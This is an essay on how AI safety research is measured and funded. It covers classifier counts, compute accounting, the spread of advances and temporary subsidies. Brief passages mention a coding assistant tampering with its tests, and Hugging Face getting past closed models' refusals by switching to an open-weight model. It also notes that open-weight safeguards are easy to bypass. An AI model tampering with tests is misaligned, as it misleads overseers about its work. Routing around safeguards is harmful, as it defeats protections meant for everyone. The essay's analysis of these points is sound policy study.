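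ETO trained a classifier to produce its own counts. CSET staff first labelled articles by hand, using a written definition that they revised over several rounds. ETO then wrote simple rules, many of them based on keywords, and kept those with at least 74 per cent precision. It used these rules together to label a larger set of articles, and trained the classifier on those labels. The 74 per cent minimum applies to each rule, so the classifier itself could be more or less precise. ETO asks readers to treat its numbers as estimates.

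The definition also affects the count. ETO includes work on bias and explainability, which some alignment researchers would leave out. It normally excludes the use of AI to detect cyber intrusions, so its figures would miss many defensive AI tools. An article that relies on better benchmark scores to show its value is less likely to count, which keeps out some capability research.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* defines safety more narrowly and puts fairness and reliability in separate classes. A language model used titles and abstracts to classify 55,794 papers accepted at three large machine-learning conferences between 2019 and 2026. It put 2,328 of them, or 4.2 per cent, in the safety class. The share rose from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026.

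ETO's broader definition and larger collection produce much higher numbers. Its *AI safety* page lists 646 articles from Carnegie Mellon University alone for 2019–2024, more than a quarter of the conference total for all institutions over a longer period. The two counts agree much better on the trend. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* also concludes that safety research is growing fast but is still a very small part of AI research.

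The conference count comes without an error rate, but other studies have published error rates for deciding whether a paper is about AI at all. *An Ensemble Approach for Research Article Identification* (2023) compared several methods. One found only 32.5 per cent of the AI articles, while another found 97.3 per cent with a precision of 91.5 per cent. *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research* (2023) estimates that its own method finds about 87 per cent of AI papers. Separating safety from capability is probably harder, because both kinds of paper describe the same models in much the same words.

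Researchers can count doubtful cases separately. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) scores each of 6,442 papers by the fraction of its safety and ethics keywords that are safety keywords. A score of 1 means pure safety, 0 means pure ethics, and anything in between is "mixed". A similar mixed class for safety and capability would show how much a total depends on doubtful papers.

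### Reading company papers by hand

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) used human reviewers to identify papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. The reviewers read titles and abstracts, read further when they were unsure, and selected 80 papers. They put each paper in the best-fitting of eleven categories, even if it was relevant to several.

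Human reviewers can still judge only the papers that the search finds. An earlier version of the study left out some relevant papers because of a bug in the code.

The largest category, 31 of the 80 papers, was better use of human feedback, the technique that also made chatbots much more useful. A reviewer who counted that work as capability research would cut the safety total to 49. Delaney and colleagues accept that there is no clear boundary between safety and capability research. They also warn that companies may keep research secret if it makes models both safer and more capable, since competitors could use it. Published papers may therefore understate the overlap.

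The hand review and the conference count agree well about neglected topics. In the hand review, Delaney and his colleagues found no papers in their category "controlling untrusted AIs", which means limiting the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned. The conference count found nine among 2,328 papers. For "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise misaligned to study them, the hand review found one paper and the conference count found five. Funders can trust gaps like these more than any total for safety research.

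### Sorting computing jobs

Records of computing jobs cover unpublished research too. They also show how much computing each project used, whereas a count of papers gives a week's work the same weight as two years' work.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each developer log every job with its chip-hours, its owner, and the code and data it uses. The developer would convert different chips into a common unit, and AI systems and staff would sort the jobs into capability and non-capability work. The developer would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error rate, and an outside auditor would check the totals.

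Some work serves both safety and capability, which makes it hard to classify. Anthropic reported that 6 per cent of its research compute went to safety. According to Soni, it classified as capability any work that advanced both equally. Work that mainly helps safety presumably still counts as safety, even if it also advances capability somewhat.

Dean and Larsen are stricter. They count computing as capability work if it has any positive effect on capability, even if it also improves safety. They leave a little room for judgement, because they describe non-capability research as having "minimal" side effects on capability.

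In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) focus more on work whose effect is uncertain. They would rather mistakenly count harmless work as capability than miss real capability work. They point out that counting everything an AI company does as capability would be simple and hard to evade, but they prefer a definition with exceptions, partly so that companies can still spend computing power on safety.

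Suppose a developer trains a "checker" model to find mistakes in code that another model has written. Human reviewers can use it to catch a coding assistant that tampers with its tests. The developer could also use the checker's results to train a better coding model. The checker uses 20,000 of the developer's 1,000,000 research chip-hours, and another 40,000 go to work that everyone agrees is safety research. Safety's share is 6 per cent if the checker counts as safety and 4 per cent if it doesn't. The table gives the most likely result under each rule.

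| Effect of the checker | Anthropic | Dean and Larsen | Westover and Sheffield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly safety, with a clear but smaller capability gain | Safety (6%) | Capability (4%) | Capability (4%) |
| Safety and capability equally | Capability (4%) | Capability (4%) | Capability (4%) |
| Safety, with an unknown effect on capability | Safety (6%) | Depends on the reviewer | Capability (4%) |

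In the first row, changing the rule cuts the measured safety share by a third, even though the research is the same. Comparing two developers' percentages is therefore useful only if both use the same rule. Testing the checker may not resolve this either, because many safety benchmarks largely measure capability.

The strict rules suit a limit on capability research, which is what Dean, Larsen, Westover and Sheffield have in mind, because a limit fails if capability work can escape it. But under strict rules the checker would compete with pure capability projects for the same allowance, so a developer might drop it. Applied to a safety subsidy, the strict rules would exclude projects that reduce risk overall but also advance capabilities moderately.

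Westover and Sheffield also treat jobs that need little computing power as negligible. That makes sense for a limit, but a funder measuring safety research can't ignore small jobs, because they make up much of the field.

It is also unclear whether anyone outside Anthropic has confirmed its figures. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of AI research at the company in November 2026. According to a summary by Globaia, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capability and safety before METR had reached conclusions on it.

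### How errors distort a measured change

Suppose a field produces 1,000 papers a year, of which 50 are about safety. A classifier detects 90 per cent of the safety papers and also labels 3 per cent of the others as safety. On average it labels 73.5 papers as safety, 45 correctly and 28.5 wrongly.

A grant then leads the researchers behind ten of the other papers to write about safety instead. The true number of safety papers rises by 20 per cent, to 60. The classifier now labels 82.2 papers as safety, 54 correctly and 28.2 wrongly, so the measured rise is only about 12 per cent. An economist who used these counts would report an elasticity of 0.6 when the true figure was 1.

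Most of the distortion comes from the false alarms. Without them, the classifier would find 45 papers and then 54, a rise of exactly 20 per cent, even though it misses a tenth of the safety papers each time.

Anyone who knows the error rates can correct for them. Let s be the true share of safety papers, m the measured share, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate. Then

m = Ds + F(1 − s)

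s = (m − F) / (D − F)

In the example, m is 7.35 per cent before the grant and 8.22 per cent after it, and the second formula converts these back to 5 and 6 per cent.

The correction needs a good estimate of F, the false-alarm rate. To estimate a rate of 3 per cent to within about one percentage point, experts would have to check roughly 1,100 papers that are not about safety. At ten minutes a paper, that would take about 183 hours. Even then, the corrected estimate of the 20 per cent rise could be from 16 to 26 per cent.

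A change in the false-alarm rate is worse. If it rises from 3 to 4 per cent while research stays the same, the classifier counts 83 papers as safety research instead of 73.5. That looks like a 13 per cent rise, slightly more than the measured effect of the successful grant.

In the conference count, safety's measured share in 2019 was 0.3 per cent, so no more than about 0.3 per cent of the other papers that year can have been wrongly counted as safety. The same error rate would explain very little of the 8.3 per cent measured in 2026. Part of the growth could still be false if the error rate has risen since 2019, for instance because more authors now describe ordinary work as safety research.

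### When money follows the label

Authors and companies have more reason to change how they describe their research once a label brings money. Some of the best evidence comes from a Chinese tax break, which Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and colleagues (2021) studied in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*. It cut a company's income tax rate from 25 to 15 per cent if the company spent at least 3, 4 or 6 per cent of its sales on research, depending on its size. A company just below its minimum could save a lot of tax by reporting slightly more research spending.

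Many companies reported research spending just above the minimum for the tax break. Their other administrative expenses were unusually low, which suggests that some had relabelled ordinary office costs as research. The economists estimate that relabelling accounted for 24.2 per cent of reported research spending. The tax break did increase real research, but by less than the companies reported.

Suppose a similar tax break led the developer in the earlier example to report 100,000 chip-hours of safety computing, up from 60,000. If 24 per cent of the new figure were relabelled work, real safety computing would have grown to 76,000 chip-hours, a rise of 27 per cent rather than the reported 67 per cent.

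Relabelling could easily be more common in AI, because a safety job and a capability job may use the same staff, chips and code. The developer could reclassify the checker by rewriting its description. Dean and Larsen propose that developers publish descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capability projects, drawn at random in proportion to the computing power they use. If a tenth of the computing labelled non-capability were really capability work, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project 96 per cent of the time. If a hundredth were, the chance would be 26 per cent. Someone would still have to recognise from the description that the project was capability work.

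Academics can relabel their work even more easily, since adding one sentence to an abstract may change the result of a classifier that uses only titles and abstracts. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found links to a list of safety organisations and funders in five of the nine safety papers from 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 from 2026. Most of the growth has therefore come from researchers outside the specialist field. They may have changed topic, as a funder would hope, or relabelled their existing work. To tell the difference, experts could read the full text of safety papers from several years, without knowing the year or the authors, and check whether the later ones are as closely concerned with safety as the earlier ones.

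## How fast AI advances spread

A company that pays for research hopes to earn the money back before rivals copy the result. If they copy it within weeks, a larger market for the invention mostly benefits the copiers. Economists use the term "appropriability" for the share of an invention's value that the inventor can keep. In Acemoglu and Linn's study, drug companies responded strongly to larger markets, but patents protect drugs unusually well. AI developers have to rely on other kinds of protection.

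### How companies protect inventions

Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, asked 650 research managers in 130 lines of American manufacturing to rate ways of protecting an invention from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective).

| Method | New processes | New products |
|---|---|---|
| Sales or service efforts | 4.55 | 5.59 |
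| Lead time | 5.11 | 5.41 |
| Getting better with experience | 5.02 | 5.09 |
| Patents to prevent copying | 3.52 | 4.33 |
| Patents to earn royalties | 3.31 | 3.75 |
| Secrecy | 4.31 | 3.57 |

Managers in the drug industry rated product patents 6.5, while those in the computer industry rated them 3.4. Of the 18 industries with at least ten responses, drugs was the only one where most managers thought product patents worked better than every alternative. This is probably because a court can easily check whether two molecules are identical. It is harder to decide whether parts of two complicated machines do the same job in the same way, and in most industries rivals could legally "invent around" a patent. A new way of training an AI model is probably even harder to protect, because a rival can use it in private.

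*Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) found much the same in a 1994 survey of 1,478 American industrial laboratories. In most industries, companies relied most on secrecy and lead time and least on patents.

Firms don't keep new technology secret for long either. Edwin Mansfield's *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985) used data from 100 American firms and found that rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop something within 12 to 18 months, and knew how a new product or process worked within about a year. Leaks do less damage to drug companies, because a drug's patent already discloses the molecule and bars rivals from selling it. Levin and colleagues estimated that a patent raised the cost of imitating a major new drug by an amount equal to 40 per cent of the inventor's research cost, compared with 7 to 15 per cent for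 major electronics products.

Companies sometimes do substantial research even when protection is weak. Levin and colleagues summarise work in which industries with a more effective means of protection introduced new products and processes faster, but no single measure of protection predicted research spending. They also point to semiconductors in the 1950s and 1960s, where progress was rapid and might have been impossible if strong patents had stopped companies from building on each other's work.

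### How far behind the followers are

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access. The time open-weight models take to match the best closed ones therefore shows how long frontier developers have capabilities that the public cannot download.

Epoch AI measured how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones, using its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly ahead of it. The average gap between the two dates was four months. It rises to six months if catching up requires a strictly higher estimated score. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months.

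The British AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier on hacking tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* looks at a newer model, GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) gives figures for December.

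| Source | What it covers | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI | Hacking, most of 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
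| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | 93 and 177 days |

Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate of a four-month gap may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers aim more at the public ones, and closed developers sometimes hold back their best models. *How far behind are open models* concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show. It also notes that testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may make the models look worse than they are. A range of three to eight months fits most of this evidence.

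A developer's lead over its closest rival is shorter. In Epoch AI's May data, OpenAI's best model scored 159.4, Google's 156.6 and Anthropic's 156.2. These differences are well within the margin of error, so none of the three closed developers clearly had a lead to protect. The best open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, scored 151.6.

The price of using AI models also falls quickly. The 2025 edition of Stanford HAI's AI Index estimated that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. At that rate, the price of a fixed level of capability falls about 60 per cent every four months. More recently, @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese report on analysis by RedMonk, put the cost of the open-weight Kimi K3 at about half that of Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model with a similar score on one combined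 index.

### How the knowledge gets out

Publication is the oldest way advances spread. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to measure how long scientific results took to spread, and found a typical delay of about three years from universities and 3.3 years between firms. For technology, the delay between the same firms was 4.8 years. Citations overstate the time it takes to learn something, because the second team has to finish and publish its own work before it can cite the first. AI researchers often post papers online before journal review, so a rival can try a method the same week.

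Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs, including knowledge of what failed, which companies rarely publish. In 43 of the 130 industries that Levin and colleagues surveyed, companies learned about a rival's new processes mainly through people. Managers in those industries rated hiring the rival's researchers at 5.1 out of 7 and talking to its employees at 4.8. A training method is a process, and frontier developers compete for the same few researchers, so AI probably resembles these industries.

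A third channel, distillation, hardly exists in other fields. A developer sends many requests to a rival's model, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It pays for access and training but avoids much of the research. Developers who object usually cite a breach of their terms of service, because lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers a model's weights.

Distillation probably copies some abilities better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, in which Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 at hacking but much worse than the leading American models. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible explanation. If so, one reason may be that closed models refuse many hacking requests, leaving a copier with fewer useful answers to train on.

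Releasing the weights gives away the most, because users can run the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot undo the release. But developers can delay it. According to @IT, Meta released the weights of Llama 2 on the day it announced the model but took 96 days to release those of Llama 3.1. Delays have generally grown, and the reasons have shifted from safety reviews to commercial considerations.

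### What a four-month lead is worth

Suppose an invention earns $1 billion a year in profit for as long as nobody else can sell it. With a discount rate r and T years of protection, its present value is

V = $1 billion × (1 − e^(−rT)) / r

A drug patent lasts 20 years from filing, and development takes several of those years, so the example assumes 12 years of protected sales. The discount rate is 10 per cent.

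| Protection | Present value |
|---|---|
| Four-month lead, then no profit | $0.33 billion |
| Six-month lead, then no profit | $0.49 billion |
| Four-month lead, then 20% of the profit until year 12 | $1.66 billion |
| Four-month lead, then half the profit until year 12 | $3.66 billion |
| Drug patent, 12 years | $6.99 billion |

The drug patent is worth about 21 times as much as the four-month lead alone. Most of that difference comes from profits made after the lead ends, so an AI developer that keeps half its profit from then on does fairly well. The comparison assumes that both inventions stay useful for 12 years. If an AI technique would be obsolete in two years, perfect protection would be worth only $1.81 billion, and a four-month lead would capture 18 per cent of that value rather than 5 per cent.

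### Weaker pull incentives

The third row of the table also describes a promise to buy. Suppose a government guarantees $1 billion a year in profit for 12 years to developers whose systems have a certain safety feature. One developer invents the feature. Four months later, four rivals copy it, and all five then share the profit equally. The inventor gets $1.66 billion, about 24 per cent of the total. To match the patent holder's reward, the government would have to promise about four times as much.

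Each rival gets $1.33 billion without doing the research, so inventing the feature is worth only $0.33 billion more than copying it. If the research costs more than that, every developer would rather wait for somebody else to do it.

This does not necessarily make the elasticity lower in AI than in medicine. An inventor who always keeps 24 per cent of the market still earns 10 per cent more when the market grows by 10 per cent. But each extra invention may cost the buyer more, and a larger market may attract more copiers, who would reduce the inventor's share.

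A funder can avoid the problem by paying the inventor directly. A prize for the first solution is worth the same however quickly others copy it, provided the judges can establish who was first and whether the solution works. That is feasible for finding software flaws but difficult for much of alignment, where researchers lack good tests. Grants avoid the problem more completely because the researcher has the money before there is anything to copy.

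### Steering alone

A leader gradually loses its lead if it alone moves effort from capability to safety. If it slows its capability progress by 10 per cent, followers who are four months behind and keep up their pace will catch it after 40 months. If it stops, they will catch it after four. Followers who depend on copying would also slow down, since they would have less to copy, but it is unclear how much of their progress depends on it. A single developer has a much smaller lead to lose, because its closed-model rivals are so close.

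Customers can also move to a developer or country that has not changed course. @IT reports that Chinese models' share of business use on OpenRouter, which gives access to many models, rose from 4.5 per cent in early 2025 to 63 per cent in the first week of July 2026. Nearly all the best open-weight models are Chinese. OpenRouter's customers are probably more willing to switch than most, and low prices could explain much of the change. Still, it shows that a developer could lose customers quickly if a safety measure made its model more expensive or less useful.

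During a cyberattack in 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, asked closed frontier models for help, but their safeguards made them refuse. It got around those safeguards by using GLM, a Chinese open-weight model, for its defence. An attacker could get around safeguards the same way, and Kimi K3 helped with attacks in the joint test without any resistance.

A government could try to block the alternative. In late July, after accusing Chinese developers of improper distillation, the White House suggested it might ban American companies from using Chinese models or impose sanctions. By the end of that week, 235 companies had signed a letter against restrictions on open models. Coordination between the main developers would address the problem more directly, but followers outside the agreement could still catch up.

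### When copying helps

Fast copying helps a funder who wants every developer to use a safety method. Suppose five equally risky developers could each halve their chance of causing a disaster with the same method. The expected number of disasters would fall by 10 per cent if only the developer that invented it used it, and by 50 per cent if all five did, for little more research spending. For grant-funded alignment research, it is therefore mostly an advantage that inventors struggle to keep the benefits of their work to themselves.

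Other developers still have to want the method. They adopted training on human feedback partly because it made models more useful, but unless a law requires it, they may ignore a method that removes knowledge about biological weapons, even if it is free. With open-weight models, users also have to cooperate. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's finding that these models' safeguards are easy to bypass because no one controls access to the models.

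The delay between closed models and downloadable ones of similar ability helps defenders who use AI tools. If a hospital's software supplier gets a closed model that can find serious flaws, it may have four to seven months to repair them before attackers can download a comparable model. AISI warns that a shorter delay leaves defenders less time. A funder could therefore do more good by helping suppliers repair flaws quickly than by paying for a slightly better tool.

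### Why the leaders still earn so much

Anthropic's revenue suggests that copying does not take away most of the leading developers' return. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) put the company's annualised revenue above $65 billion, even though they consider GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the tasks behind the growth in its revenue. Revenue is not profit, but this much revenue is hard to reconcile with a lead being worth nothing after four months.

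The old surveys suggest an explanation. Managers rated sales and service, lead time and experience above patents as ways to protect new products, and a frontier developer has all three. It can also replace its model before followers catch up, so customers who always want the best one keep paying. These advantages protect the developer's whole business more than they protect any single technique. A small safety company that sells one method to developers has much less protection. This is another reason promises to buy will probably work better for software-repair tools than for alignment techniques.

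Scarce computing power also protects the leaders. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the amount of text the world's AI chips can process is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold. A rival with an equally good model cannot take many customers if it lacks the chips to serve them. Kimi K3 is free to download but too large for most users to run on their own machines. The estimate is informal and Epoch AI calls the comparison difficult, so the shortage may ease sooner than the estimate implies.

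Narayanan and Kapoor make a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), arguing that organisations adopt AI slowly in high-risk uses because they have to test it, satisfy regulators and change how people work. Hospitals will therefore probably take years to adopt a system that programmers adopt in a week, which gives governments more time to set rules for high-risk uses. But slow adoption does little to help the inventor of a safety technique. If a hospital takes two years to choose a supplier, the inventor's four-month lead may end long before the first sale.

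## Whether a temporary push lasts

A funder would rather pay for safety research for ten years than indefinitely. Economists have a serious argument that a temporary subsidy can be enough in energy. Older climate models took technological progress as given, and *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* (2022) notes that economists using them recommended a carbon tax that keeps rising. Acemoglu and colleagues used a model in which policy can change what scientists work on, and found that a government can sometimes end its subsidies once clean technology has overtaken dirty technology.

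The argument that a temporary push can have lasting effects needs three premises. Users must be able to replace the dirty technology with the clean one. Advances in each technology must mainly help further work on that same technology, so that better batteries make battery research more rewarding but do little for engine research. Finally, the clean technology must be able to overtake the dirty one, after which scientists choose to work on it because it pays better.

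### How long the subsidy has to last

In the earlier example, clean machines were half as good as dirty ones, the two inputs were close substitutes (ε = 3) and research was equally hard in both sectors. In their own numerical exercise, Acemoglu and colleagues use five-year periods and long-run growth of 2 per cent a year. So suppose that a sector's machines get 10 per cent better every five years if all the scientists work there, and don't improve if none do. The smallest subsidy that sends every scientist into clean research is then

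q = 1.1^(1/3) × (Ad / Ac)^(4/3) − 1

where Ad and Ac are the quality of dirty and clean machines, and the factor 1.1^(1/3) is the small correction that the earlier example ignored.

| Years of subsidy so far | Quality of clean machines (dirty = 100) | Subsidy needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 160% |
| 10 | 61 | 102% |
| 20 | 73 | 56% |
| 30 | 89 | 21% |
| 35 | 97 | 7% |
| 40 | 107 | None |

The government can end the subsidy for clean research after 40 years. If it stops after 30, clean machines are still slightly behind, and every scientist goes back to dirty research. Thirty years later, clean machines are again only half as good as dirty ones, as they were before the subsidy.

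Starting late is also expensive. If the government waits ten years, dirty machines improve by 21 per cent, and the subsidy then has to start at 235 per cent and last 50 years.

The harm from such a delay depends heavily on the assumptions. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that delaying both the subsidy and the carbon tax by ten years is as bad as losing 8.5 per cent of consumption if ε is 10 and people discount the future by 0.1 per cent a year. With ε at 3 and a discount rate of 1.5 per cent, the loss is 0.04 per cent.

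The timetable also assumes that every scientist switches. If only 60 per cent do, clean machines improve by 6 per cent every five years and dirty ones by 4 per cent, so clean machines take about 180 years to catch up. If fewer than half switch, the gap widens. But if progress were faster, so that a year of everyone's work made clean machines 50 per cent better, the 40 years would shrink to two. A safer kind of AI could therefore catch up quickly, but only if it attracted more research than the kind it was meant to replace.

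### Moving research without ending the harm

Even a permanent change in research may leave the harmful technology in use. As clean machines improve, workers move to the clean sector, which reduces dirty production. But the economy also gets richer and can afford more machines of both kinds, and the dirty input becomes relatively scarce, so its price rises. Which effect is larger depends on whether ε is above 1/(1 − α), which is 1.5 in the example.

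Dirty production eventually falls by about 9 per cent every five years if ε is 3, but grows by about 2 per cent if ε is 1.2, even though nobody is improving dirty machines any more. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that the second case needs permanent regulation. In AI, that could mean rules on running older, more dangerous models long after researchers lose interest in them.

In a two-region version of the model, Acemoglu and colleagues found that regulation in the richer region alone may be enough to avoid a global disaster if the inputs are close enough substitutes. Other countries would probably adopt a safer AI design in the same way if it also performed better, but they would not adopt a safety measure that only adds cost.

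### Evidence that past research matters

The car-engine study is the best test of whether knowledge builds within each direction. Hémous (2024) explains in *Green Innovation* that he and his co-authors calculated a separate fuel price for each company. They averaged prices from 25 countries, giving more weight to countries where the company had patented before the study period and to countries with larger economies. Two companies based in the same city could therefore face different prices if they sold cars in different places. The economists measured knowledge from other companies in a similar way, using the places where each company's inventors had worked.

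*Clean vs Dirty innovation* (2010), an early presentation of the study, reports that companies with more past clean patents were more likely to choose clean research, while those with more dirty patents were less likely to. The pattern could partly reflect lasting differences between companies, such as a chief executive who likes electric cars. But Aghion and colleagues also found that other companies' work influenced these choices, which a chief executive's tastes would not easily explain.

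Surprisingly, in the early results, a higher fuel price did more to push companies towards clean research if they held many patents on dirty technologies. So companies with a long history in one technology are not necessarily the hardest to redirect, which is mildly encouraging for anyone hoping to influence frontier AI developers.

Research on a new technology can lose momentum before the technology overtakes the established one. The green share of all patents rose rapidly in the 1990s and 2000s but stopped growing after the 2008 financial crisis.

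### Nuclear reactors

Nuclear power shows how long an early push can last. Most power reactors use ordinary water, known as light water, to cool the core. According to Nuclear Engineering International, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributes light water's success largely to the US Navy, which adopted it early and developed it heavily for submarines. By the time electricity companies wanted reactors, light water had a long head start.

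The Navy's choice of light-water reactors outlasted the original reason for it by decades, though the Navy was not trying to steer civilian power. Light water still dominated reactor construction after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Cowan thinks it may have been an inferior technology that won because it was early. This is hard to check because the rival designs never received as much development, which might have revealed faults in them too.

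For AI, the timing matters most. The Navy chose a design before a civilian market existed, but a funder promoting a new AI design today would compete with products that already earn tens of billions of dollars a year.

### How AI settled on its current methods

The current paradigm in AI, meaning the general way researchers build systems, is to train very large neural networks (layers of simple connected units) on huge amounts of data. Sara Hooker argues in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. Researchers had many of the main ideas behind neural networks decades before the networks worked well, but ordinary processors ran them too slowly. Graphics chips, designed for video games, turned out to suit them. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train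 a network that could recognise cats. Hooker notes that a year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

Success then attracted more chips, software and students to the same methods. In *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (2020), Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos found that the range of topics in AI papers had stopped widening. Companies published less varied work than universities but had more influence, and they concentrated on methods that need a lot of data and computing power. Both works predate ChatGPT, so they are better evidence of how the field reached its current paradigm than of how firmly it is stuck there.

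More recently, The Economist counted 29 independent research laboratories founded over two years, which had raised $23 billion between them, according to Singh (2026) in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* Fewer than 35 per cent had released a commercial product, so investors are willing to fund research with no early sales. A scientist with a strong reputation can probably get an unusual idea funded.

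However, only part of the $23 billion is a bet against the current paradigm. Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion, but its platform, Tinker, extends existing methods by helping customers adjust AI models to their own needs. Safe Superintelligence has raised a reported $8 billion, including $5 billion from Nvidia, which has little reason to back a design that would run better on somebody else's chips. The total is also small next to spending on the current paradigm. At $11.5 billion a year, it equals about 1.6 per cent of the capital expenditure that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan for 2026. It therefore looks fairly easy to test an alternative to the current paradigm, but much harder to develop one at full scale.

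### Could a safer paradigm win?

Some groups are already looking for safer ways to build AI. Singh describes Cognitive Emulation, an architecture that the company Conjecture has investigated as a way to limit what a system can do and make it reason in ways that people can follow and control. The non-profit Institute for Responsible Superintelligence is working on safety mechanisms whose guarantees people can analyse before a system goes into use. If either approach matched ordinary models in performance, developers might adopt it and keep improving it without a subsidy.

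The usual objection is that a safer design will be slightly worse at everything else and will therefore lose to its competitors. The two-technology model supports this. If a safer design is 10 per cent less capable, research on it earns about 13 per cent less than research on the leading design when ε is 3, but about 47 per cent less when ε is 10. A higher ε means the designs are closer substitutes, which makes a lasting switch possible but also means that a small disadvantage in capability greatly reduces the return on safer research.

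Plastic billiard balls replaced ivory ones mainly because they were cheaper, although the change was also good for elephants. Solar power is the best counterexample, since governments subsidised it for decades, partly for environmental reasons, while it was still much more expensive than coal. Sceptics reply that solar panels might have become cheap anyway, which is hard to settle, and that solar still supplies only a small part of the world's total energy. That small share reflects how long it takes to replace an energy system more than whether the subsidies worked.

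The sceptics would rather add safeguards to the existing technology or restrict its use. That seems right for most of safety funders' money, because a temporary push would have to attract more research than the current paradigm does. The case for small grants to alternative designs is stronger. In another version of their model, Acemoglu and colleagues let dirty production depend on a resource, such as oil, that runs out. As the resource gets more expensive, research moves to clean technology without any subsidy. If AI developers ran short of data or electricity for the current paradigm, they would likewise look for another, which would not necessarily be safer. A safer design would have a better chance of being chosen if it already worked on a small scale.

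### Research that improves the leading paradigm

Most safety research tries to make current systems safer rather than replace them. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a similar case in energy, where there is only one kind of machine and scientists can make it either more productive or less polluting. Subsidies for reducing pollution can still prevent a disaster, but the government has to pay them permanently. They also reduce long-run growth, because they take scientists away from raising productivity.

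The work of making machines cleaner never finishes. Suppose machines become four times as productive and companies therefore use four times as many. With α at one third, scientists have to halve the model's measure of how dirty each machine is just to keep total pollution constant, and they have to halve it again each time productivity quadruples. Making machines cleaner doesn't make further work on productivity less profitable, so research never shifts toward cleaner machines on its own.

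In the car data, Hémous separates "grey" patents, which make combustion engines more efficient, from purely dirty ones. A 1 per cent rise in fuel prices reduced purely dirty patents by about 0.8 per cent. Its effect on grey patents was positive but below 0.3 per cent, and not statistically significant. Higher prices did little to encourage improvements to the old engine, although a modest effect is still possible. Air conditioners, by contrast, did become more efficient after energy prices rose. If AI resembles cars in this respect, a price signal that leads developers to try a different design may do much less to make them improve the safety of the one they have.

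The premise about knowledge holds only partly for safety research. Good evaluation methods and experienced researchers remain useful from one AI model to the next, but a method for detecting lies in one model may fail on its successor. In the energy model, a temporary push can still last if clean and dirty research borrow some knowledge from each other, provided that clean research can eventually advance mainly on its own knowledge. Safety research can't advance that way, because each new generation of AI models brings new behaviour to study.

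Safety research also can't displace capability research by overtaking it. If electric cars become better than petrol cars, drivers stop buying petrol cars. A method that stops models from deceiving people may make those models more valuable, but it doesn't make capability research obsolete.

### When funding has to continue

A temporary push can still work for one-time costs. A grant can train a researcher who then stays in the field for twenty years, or pay for the first version of a software-repair tool that hospitals keep buying. Training on human feedback needed no permanent subsidy because customers liked the result. Temporary funding best suits projects that will eventually have paying customers, so a funder should ask who those customers will be before planning to stop funding.

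Funding has to continue where the benefit goes mostly to people who never buy the system. For example, developers have to remove knowledge about biological weapons from every new AI model. A charge for causing harm could replace part of the subsidy by giving developers their own reason to do the work, but it would have to be permanent too. In the version of the economic model with one kind of machine, the best policy still combines a carbon tax with research subsidies, provided that patents expire or scientists build on one another's work.

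"Permanent" here means for as long as AI systems keep becoming more capable, which affects how to raise the money. An endowment of $2.5 billion that earns 4 per cent a year above inflation can pay for $100 million of research a year. But if the cost of keeping models safe grows by more than 4 per cent a year, no endowment can cover it indefinitely. Funding set as a share of developers' research spending would grow along with the systems that need to be made safe.

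## How long steering takes

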